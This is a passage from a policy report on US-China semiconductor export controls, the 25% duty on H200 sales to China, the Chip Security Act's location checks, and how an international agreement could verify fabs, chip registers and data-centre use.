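China can also retaliate against American export controls with its own. Since April 2025 it has required licences to export seven rare earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in high-performance magnets. In October 2025 it announced controls on five more elements, and on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. The controls on foreign products were China's version of the foreign direct product rule. A product could need a licence if Chinese rare earths made up just 0.1% of its value, or $30 in a $30,000 accelerator. Officials planned to decide case by case on exports for making the most advanced chips.

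The announcement came ten days after BIS had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, each government suspended its new rule for a year. The retaliation therefore won a concession on US export controls. American fabs would not have prevented this, because the United States also needed the magnets for cars and weapons.

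China's suspension of new rare earth controls was due to end on November 10, 2026. The day before, China extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments formalised the longer truce before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi.

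China separately suspended its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States for a year, and has now extended that suspension to January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US (December 2024) | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
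| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products (October 2025) | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the April 2025 licences remain a source of pressure even during the truce. Officials decide on each application, so they could slow supplies without announcing anything.

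Relocation increases American exposure to some of these measures. The gallium ban applied to buyers in the United States, so a fab in Taiwan could still buy metal that a fab in Arizona could not. The effect on leading-edge logic would be small because these chips use little gallium. But China could later ban exports of other materials, and each new fab in Arizona would be another American buyer it could target.

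Allied governments face the same threat. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, over concerns about how its owner was running it. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. An ally that has been through this may hesitate to tighten controls on China at Washington's request, regardless of the tariff it faces.

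### Bills on chip location and chipmaking machines

Republicans in Congress want to attach tighter controls to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to include three chip bills, and that Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, gave the last necessary approval on December 3.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
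|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Due to join the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips abroad | Due to join the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China; press allies to do the same | Due to join the defence bill, but may slip to 2027 |
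| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad | The AI Overwatch Act contains similar language |

The MATCH Act is the least certain. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego has said it is too broad and that Congress may not be able to amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on December 9 and 10 to argue against the act.

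#### How a location check would work

The Chip Security Act applies most directly to the diversion of chips after they are sold. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after passage to require a security mechanism on covered chips going abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), which examines the version that a House committee passed in March, notes that Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The bill does not require the audits to be random, so a buyer who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand.

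The strictest option is a ping, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 km away. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, cannot reply in under 26 milliseconds. A fast reply can therefore prove that the chip is not in China, though it cannot give the chip's exact address. A slow reply is inconclusive because network delays could also explain it.

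The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster's account has become more credible since November 30, when Nvidia announced that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, which can support US government audits. Some of the bill's supporters also have an interest in it, since three companies that wrote to Congress in its favour develop location technology.

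The bill would apply to chips from Taiwanese fabs as well as American ones. If it passes, BIS could learn more about where AI chips are than it would if TSMC built every fab it has planned for Arizona.

### When relocation makes the controls work better

Smugglers can choose where to place an order, so if BIS inspected fabs in Arizona closely but could not inspect those in Taiwan, a front company like the one in the earlier example would order from Taiwan. The Taiwanese government projects that Taiwan will have 85% of combined American and Taiwanese leading-edge capacity in 2030. American inspections would catch few illegal orders unless TSMC applied the same customer checks at all its plants or Taiwan's inspectors were as strict. Relocation helps most if what BIS learns in Arizona, for instance about how TSMC approves customers, also improves its checks on orders in Taiwan.

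The benefit also depends on where companies package the chips. If companies finish accelerators in the United States, customs officers can inspect them at the border and BIS can require a location check before export. That will not be possible for most of Arizona's output until US packaging plants open.

Relocating chipmaking to the United States would matter most if Taiwan stopped cooperating, but the tariffs encouraging the move could make export controls harder to enforce. If the tariffs push data centres abroad, as CCIA expects, licensed sales to those data centres would give resellers more chips to divert.

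For chipmaking machines, the effect depends on how Washington uses the tariffs. If it offers the Netherlands and Japan tariff relief in exchange for limits on servicing, the tariffs that bring fabs to Arizona could also slow SMIC. If it keeps raising tariffs after allies have made concessions, those allies have less reason to make more, and BIS would have to rely on the foreign direct product rule against governments whose cooperation had made the rule unnecessary.

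## The 25% duty on AI chips bound for China

The duty Trump imposed in January is the only case so far in which the United States has combined a tariff and an export control in a single policy. BIS lets American companies sell certain AI chips to China only if the chips first pass through the United States, where customs officials charge the 25% duty on arrival.

The arrangement began as a share of revenue. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, writes that in August 2025 Trump offered to license Nvidia's H20 chip for China if the company paid the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December he extended the offer to the faster H200, at 25%. BIS issued a new licensing rule on January 13, 2026, a day before the proclamation.

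### Which chips the duty covers

The proclamation in the Federal Register identifies the taxed chips by their memory bandwidth, which is how fast data moves between the processor and its memory, and by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which chipmakers count as two operations, so the speed they advertise is normally 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

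Nvidia's H200 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed, which would give a TPP of 31,664, by assuming that the chip can skip the zeros in its data. The proclamation rules out that assumption.

The duty applies to chips in either of two bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second (GB/s)
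- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s

The H200 is in the lower band and AMD's MI325X is in the upper one. The table compares them with three similar or newer chips.

| Chip | 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Duty | BIS policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 3,350 GB/s | None | Case by case |
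| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | 25% | Case by case |
| AMD MI300X | 2,610 trillion | 20,880 | 5,300 GB/s | None | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 2,610 trillion | 20,880 | 6,000 GB/s | 25% | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 trillion | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | None | Presumption of denial |

The B200 is too fast for either band, and Nvidia's newer Rubin processors are faster still. BIS would almost certainly refuse to license them for China, so there is no China trade in them to tax. The duty therefore applies to chips that Washington was willing to let China buy, and not to the ones American data centres most want.

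The duty does not cover the H100 and MI300X because their memory is slower, although BIS could license them too. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours strict export controls, assumes that the administration will approve only the two chips it can tax. A chipmaker could not easily avoid the duty by slowing the H200's memory, because BIS limits the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States in January, and applicants have to explain any change in a chip's specifications.

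### From Taiwan to China by way of the United States

An H200 takes four steps to reach a Chinese customer:

1. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan on a 4 nm process and packages it with high-bandwidth memory.
2. The importer brings the accelerator into the United States and pays the 25% duty. The exemptions do not apply, because the buyer will use the chip in China.
3. An independent laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
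4. Nvidia sends BIS the laboratory's certificate and exports the chips under a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) blocks two obvious ways to avoid the duty. Its case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. The laboratory must also test the chips inside US customs territory, which excludes foreign trade zones.

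The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It checks that the chips' processing performance, memory and connections to other chips are no better than the application states.

Trump described the charge as a quarter of the chips' sale value, but with the figures from the earlier example, it could be from $820 to $7,500 a chip, depending on how customs values the import.

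#### What the exporter has to promise

BIS attached several other conditions to the licences:

- Sales to China must not delay American orders or take foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- The chips must not go to military users or blacklisted companies, and those users must not have remote access to them.
- The Chinese buyer has to describe its physical security and how it screens its cloud customers.
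- The exporter has to list the intended cloud users from China, Russia and six other countries.
- Total exports of a chip to China and Macau must stay at or below 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

The cap is half of all sales to American customers since the chip's launch. CNAS estimates that Nvidia has sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, so China could buy up to 850,000. Including AMD's chips, the total is equivalent to about 890,000 H200s. That total will not grow much, because American buyers have moved to faster chips.

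CNAS calculated in January that the cap was about twice what Chinese fabs would produce in 2026. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for Huawei alone is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s. Exports at the cap would therefore roughly double the supply China gets from Huawei.

CNAS considers the conditions almost unenforceable. The H200 competes with Blackwell for the same scarce TSMC capacity, so it is hard to see how Nvidia could promise that sales to China would not reduce supply to American customers. The promise would be more credible for chips already in stock. BIS can also change the policy or approve sales above the cap, so the limit constrains exporters more than the administration.

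Oddly, the rule is also stricter on Chinese companies' data centres abroad than on those in China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, can seek H200s for a site in China, but a request for the same chips in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial.

### What China has bought

China has been less willing than the United States to let the sales go ahead. In January its customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary, according to CNAS. By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

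Beijing relaxed its position slightly in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

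By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. There was still demand on the mainland, where sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier.

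On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October 25 but was no longer shipping them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) interprets the decision as reluctance to keep testing Washington's patience, but the unsold chips in Hong Kong are at least as good an explanation.

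The two figures are hard to reconcile. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales or Reuters' sources overestimated how many there were. The licensed chips made up about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter.

Chinese companies have spent far more on chips outside the arrangement. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over three million of a slower Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export controls, worth more than $35 billion at list price. They have also rented faster chips in data centres abroad, but that is becoming harder. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19 BIS has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant"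 computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

### Should Washington sell access at a price?

Supporters of the arrangement can cite the revenue it would raise. If China bought all 850,000 H200s allowed under the cap and customs valued each at $30,000, the duty would raise $6.4 billion, roughly 0.1% of a year's federal revenue. The duty on the sales Nvidia reported for the autumn quarter would have been at most $600 million, and much less if customs used a lower value.

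BIS also learns things from the testing and paperwork that it would not learn about a smuggled chip, such as who bought it and which cloud customers will use it. But the laboratory does not examine the chip again after it leaves the country. CNAS thinks it unrealistic to expect Chinese cloud companies to report customers against the Communist Party's wishes, and Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services. A location check like the one in the Chip Security Act would do more to show where the chips went.

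Jensen Huang's main argument was that if Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will have fewer customers and less money to improve its own. In April he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Beijing seems to agree that imported chips would hurt Chinese chipmakers, since it has been holding back imports to protect demand for Chinese processors. A plan to keep China dependent on American chips fails if the Chinese government can anticipate it and block the imports.

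The most serious objection is that Washington now accepts payment for relaxing a security control. If an H200 would help the Chinese military, the duty does not change that. The revenue also gives the government a reason to approve more sales, and CNAS expects chipmakers to use the precedent to press for sales of faster chips. The charge rose from 15% to 25% as the chip on offer improved, which suggests that Washington might also allow Blackwell sales for a fee.

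The evidence since January does not show that revenue from the duty is driving US policy. The duty has raised little, and it makes each sale less attractive than a free licence would. In November the administration restricted Chinese access to overseas data centres, even though the investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, thinks this could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in revenue next year. But Washington has not yet had to choose between large duty revenue and tighter controls, because China has bought so few chips.

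### Is the duty a tax on exports?

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it uncertain whether the 25% duty is lawful.

The Supreme Court has read the clause broadly, striking down taxes on export shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports because both burdened the process of exporting. The H200 duty arguably does the same, since the chips would probably not enter the United States at all if BIS did not require testing there. Dong, a lawyer at a group that litigates over the safety of science and technology, thinks this route weakens the government's position because the H200 is shipped to China from American soil. The H20 would have gone to China directly from Taiwan, so it was doubtful whether the clause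 covered it.

The government can reply that it collects the money when the chips enter the country, under a law that allows import duties. The Congressional Research Service notes that some chips for domestic use might also be subject to the duty, while American-made chips sold to China would not. On this view, the duty works like an ordinary tariff that favours domestic production.

It is also debatable whether Section 232 covers a duty that seems designed to collect money on imports the government itself requires. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bans any fee "in connection with" an export licence application. Dong considers the duty a plain violation of that ban, but the Congressional Research Service is more cautious because it found no court decisions interpreting the ban.

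The chipmakers have little reason to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing their licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January, but only to see company records. Dong argues that many others could sue, including cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, AI developers that compete with Chinese labs, and states that collect less tax because the duty reduces Nvidia's profits.

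### An American-made chip would owe nothing

An H200 made entirely in the United States would owe no import duty because nobody would import it. If Washington charged the same 25% when the chip left the country, it would be taxing an export. Moving production to the United States would therefore end the payment but not the licence requirement. This is an inference from the rules, because no company yet makes such a chip. But the Congressional Research Service also observes that manufacturers could avoid the duty on China-bound chips by making them in the United States.

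The January duty was meant to secure America's own supply, but it gives companies little reason to move production to the United States for American customers. It gives them more reason to move production of chips bound for China, which get no exemption. Even the lowest duty on those chips, $820, is more than the extra $592 it would cost to make the die in Arizona in the earlier example. Nobody would build a fab for a trade that Nvidia has stopped, but TSMC could in principle use its existing 4 nm lines.

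Companies might be able to avoid the duty without moving die production. Customs officials normally classify bare dies under a code that the duty does not cover. A company that imported Taiwanese dies and Korean memory separately, then packaged them in the United States, would probably owe nothing under the January duty. This will become possible when US packaging plants open, from about 2028.

Without the duty, BIS could still require a test and a licence for these chips, but Washington would lose the revenue. An administration that had approved sales for that revenue would have less reason to continue them, while one that had approved them to keep a trade truce with China might let them continue untaxed.

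Congress could repeal the ban on licence fees, but it can't authorise a tax that the Export Clause forbids. A charge that matched the cost of government services, such as reviewing licences, might survive in court, but a 25% share of the chip's value would be very hard to defend on that basis. Congress could still tax the profits. The Supreme Court has upheld a general income tax on a company that mainly exported, because the tax did not single out exports.

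## What an agreement to monitor AI chips would have to check

A monitoring agreement has to convince rivals, most likely the United States and China, that neither is secretly using AI chips for something both have agreed to give up, whereas an export control has to keep chips away from a buyer. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because a state that held back alone could fall behind.

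Proposals differ in what states would give up. Baker and colleagues have in mind rules such as testing a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely, and they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Members would also have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility.

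### How the limit affects the checking

A treaty with a lower limit on training has more to check. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellite images reliably show data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s or more, but may not show smaller ones. A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s would break the draft treaty's training limit in 28 hours if each chip ran at half its top speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, as the treaty's commentary assumes for training.

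The table shows the same calculation for other limits listed in *How to Catch a GPU*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁵ operations, and two plans, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, propose 10²⁷.

| Proposal | Limit on one training run | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ operations | 28 hours |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ operations | 12 days |
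| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ operations | 3.2 years |

With a limit of 10²⁷ training operations, inspectors could almost ignore data centres too small for satellites to find, but only for a while, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. The draft treaty's commentary estimates that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

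With a limit of 10²⁴, inspectors have to track the chips as well as find the buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips whatever the limit, because few plants make them while tens of thousands of data centres could house them.

### How ready the checks are

Two papers rate the methods that such an agreement could use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates a method's readiness as high if it faces no technological hurdles, medium if it needs significant effort, and low if it lacks even a working prototype. Ansari calls a method deployable if it already works and near-term if it needs only engineering, and classes the rest as needing research or speculative.

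| Check | Barnett and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect declared fabs | Medium | Deployable for basic monitoring, near-term for full control of production |
| Watch for new fabs | High | Deployable |
| Track chips through makers and sellers | High | Near-term |
| Locate chips remotely | Low | Near-term in software, needs research for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Inspect data centres | High | Deployable |
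| Measure from outside what chips are running | High | Deployable if the operator cooperates, near-term if not |
| Meter use on the chip itself | Low | Needs research |

Both papers rate checks that rely on inspectors with site access as more ready than electronic checks that would replace the inspectors. A state that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to let foreign officials into its plants and data centres.

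### Declared and undeclared fabs

Each member would begin by listing its advanced fabs. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities worldwide that make cutting-edge AI chips. The draft treaty would monitor these facilities and the other main stages of production, and would halt AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not track.

Arms control offers a partial precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years, weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a missile, and x-ray some of them. Watching the gates would achieve much less at a chip plant, because wafers move in sealed boxes of 25 and a box of AI processors looks the same from outside as a box of phone chips. Inspectors would have to see inside the plant, where chipmakers keep their most valuable secrets.

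Inspectors could also learn what a fab is making from the designs sent to it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests working with the three companies that dominate chip-design software, and with foundries, which give each customer a design kit specific to the foundry's process. Independent laboratories could then take finished chips apart to check that they match the designs. The paper proposes these checks to stop companies from designing better AI chips, but they would also help inspectors tell AI wafers from others. A cheating government could commission its own design software, though it would still need a fab to make the chip.

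Nobody could hide a fab for frontier AI chips today, but *How to Catch a GPU* warns that this could change if weaker chips, which a smaller and simpler fab could make, became enough to break the agreement. Even then, the fab would be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes adding a register of critical chipmaking tools and components, so that inspectors could ask where each machine had gone.

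If China built its own lithography machines, ASML's records would no longer help to locate new Chinese fabs. Fabs in states outside the agreement are a separate problem, because nobody would count their output even if their locations were known.

### Counting wafers and chips

The largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 mm, an area of 858 mm². A wafer 300 mm across has an area of 70,686 mm², enough for 82 such dies if none of it went to waste. But the wafer is round, so dies at its edge are incomplete. A standard approximation subtracts them, where d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of a die:

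dies per wafer ≈ π × d² / (4 × A) − π × d / √(2 × A) = 82.4 − 22.8 ≈ 60

The H100's die is slightly smaller, at 814 mm², so about 63 fit on a wafer. With 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 80%, each wafer gives 48 good dies. At one die each, 100,000 accelerators therefore need about 2,083 wafers, which is about a tenth of a month's output at a plant that makes 20,000 wafers a month.

Newer accelerators use more than one die. Nvidia's B200 joins two dies of nearly the maximum size.

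| Dies in each accelerator | Wafers for 100,000 accelerators | Share of the plant's monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,083 | 10% |
| 2 | 4,167 | 21% |
| 4 | 8,333 | 42% |

By the measure in US export rules, a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 44,000 B200s match 100,000 H100s. Those B200s need about 1,830 wafers, slightly fewer than the H100s would. An agreement that limited the number of accelerators would therefore give companies a reason to put more dies in each one. Inspectors should count dies, or total processing performance, instead.

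#### What a small undercount is worth

Suppose the plant leaves 1% of its wafers out of its reports, and all the unreported wafers carry AI processors. Those 200 wafers a month would yield 9,600 good dies, or about 115,000 in a year. If the operator could also get the memory and packaging, one month's dies would nearly fill a data centre of 10,000 H100s. Satellites might not find a data centre of that size, and it could exceed the draft treaty's limit in just over a day. Even one wafer yields enough dies for three of the clusters that the draft treaty would require members to declare.

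An operator could also report every wafer but hide some of the dies by understating the yield. If the true yield is 80% and the plant reports 70%, six good dies from each wafer go unrecorded. A plant that made 1,600 AI wafers a month, 8% of its output, could hide 9,600 dies a month. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that the reported yield was false, since yields differ between designs and rise as engineers gain experience.

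Inspectors would have to account for faulty dies as well as good ones. The draft treaty treats a broken AI chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. The same rule would have to cover bare dies that fail their tests, which a fab would normally discard.

#### Checking one count against another

Most of the records inspectors need already exist, because fabs log each wafer's progress to trace defects. Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether the operator had shown them every record. To check, they could compare the number of finished and scrapped wafers with the number of blank wafers the plant bought. Most blank-wafer suppliers are in a different country from the fab.

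Sales of high-bandwidth memory would provide another check on the number of chips made. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes, so 100,000 of them need 8 million gigabytes, nearly all of which would have to come from the three main suppliers. A plant that hid 100,000 dies would need a memory supplier willing to falsify its records too. This check would not work on accelerators that use other kinds of memory, as many of Huawei's do.

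### An identity for every chip

An accurate count of chips does not show who ends up with them. TSMC knew how many dies it had made for Sophgo, but not that they would reach Huawei. Members would need a register that identified each chip and recorded each owner. Scher and Thiergart think states could set one up in under a year.

The draft treaty's register would list the type, location and, where available, serial number of the chips in every declared cluster. Members would have to update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chip, at home or abroad, they would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give each company a reason to check its customers before selling to them.

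Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose that 1% of the chips on a register are missing and inspectors check 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have a 95% chance of noticing a loss. If only one chip in 1,000 is missing, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. On a register of a million chips, that would still be 1,000 missing chips, enough for more than 60 clusters above the draft treaty's threshold. Random audits are good at catching large diversions, but someone who diverted chips slowly could stay below the level that audits are likely to detect.

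The owner must also be unable to fake a chip's identity. Someone could move a printed serial number from a real accelerator to a dummy. The H100 can prove its identity with a built-in cryptographic key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could keep such a key secret from the most capable governments. Ansari mentions that chips might instead be identified by tiny differences left by manufacturing, but this method needs more research.

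#### Locating chips from a distance

A chip that can prove its identity can also help prove its location by answering a ping quickly enough. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use tracking software, which already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The software uses server data and the delay in replies to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

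This makes the low rating that Barnett and colleagues gave in 2025 look out of date for commercial owners who cooperate, though the rating may still be right for governments. A state that extracted a chip's key could put it in another device at the declared address and use the real chip elsewhere. Location checks are therefore closer to being ready for catching smugglers than for verifying a treaty.

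### Declaring data centres and finding the rest

Under the draft treaty, members would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, move it to a declared facility if necessary, and list it. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors might need to reach each site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. None of this requires new technology, but the work would be enormous because officials have never made such a list.

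The scheme is weakest at detecting undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed every smaller one. The larger sites stand out because they have cooling towers or large chiller plants on fairly small buildings. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

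Electricity records are of limited help in identifying AI chips. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but that load could equally come from a factory, a hospital or a cryptocurrency mine. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

Satellites can reliably find only sites with at least 10,000 H100s, 625 times the draft treaty's threshold of 16. The treaty's commentary proposes filling the gap with sales records, interviews, police work and rewards for whistleblowers. These methods could work well if the government wants to find the chips, but if it is hiding them, other states would have to rely on their own spies and on insiders willing to risk talking.

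### What the chips are running

Many permitted uses of AI chips look much like forbidden ones, so inspectors also need to know what declared data centres are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
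- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Checks that depend on people could start fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff. Baker and colleagues think technical checks could eventually give states confidence, but expect that operators could evade them until engineers have done much more work.

For now, inspectors could stay on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were running, the draft treaty would make the owner switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This is crude but reliable, though any useful work the chips would have done would be lost.

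Measurements from outside the chips could avoid some of that loss. Ansari reports that software using data on power, network traffic and processor use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The operators in those tests were cooperating, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on operators who disguise training as something else.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit what the chips can do. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which involves sending little more than text, but could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange updates to the model. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment. But researchers are steadily reducing how much data training runs need to exchange,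 which weakens the limit. Ansari notes that companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though these are small compared with leading models.

### Meters and locks inside the chip

On-chip mechanisms could do much of this work without resident inspectors. Ansari compares three designs for a meter that would count a chip's operations.

The cheapest design would adapt the counters that the H100 already has. Engineers added these to find faults, and an owner with access to the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, could probably interfere with them. A second design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which would disable part of it unless a regulator kept renewing a licence. Together, the circuits would use less than 1% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. A third would seal the accelerator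 in a tamper-resistant case with a separate security processor that monitored everything going in or out. The case would be easier to protect than thousands of circuits, but anyone who broke into the processor would defeat the whole system.

Another advantage of a sealed case is that technicians could fit it to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version that only proved a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. A new accelerator with built-in mechanisms would take longer, because companies would have to design and test it and replace the chips they already had.

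Each side would also have to trust the other's hardware. Chinese officials would want to know that an American-designed meter had no secret way to steal data or shut down their chips, and American officials would have the same worry about Huawei's. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both governments examine the designs and test finished chips, but Barnett and colleagues give a low readiness rating to methods for checking that new chips contain the right mechanisms.

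Ansari argues that it is enough for a meter to show reliably that someone has broken into it, like a seal on a nuclear container. That is a more realistic aim for engineers than a meter no one can break into, but inspectors would still have to visit to check the seals.

The mechanisms Congress is considering are much weaker than this. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require any mechanism that could impair a chip, such as a kill switch. The bill would help US officials locate exported chips, but not learn what the chips were running.

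### Which checks depend on where the plants are

Every new fab and packaging plant adds a site for inspectors to check, whichever country it is in. Most of the plants TSMC is building are in Taiwan, so demand for chips is adding more sites than relocation is. New plants could be easier to inspect than old ones if they are designed with inspection in mind. The IAEA already publishes advice on doing this for nuclear facilities, and chipmakers could still do it for the Arizona fabs they have not yet finished.

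Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which makes it hard for Taiwan to join a treaty. The draft treaty's commentary suggests copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect those facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. A fab in Arizona would need no such arrangement, because the United States would be a founding member and could admit inspectors itself. The chip agreement would still need Taiwan, because most of the fabs would remain there.

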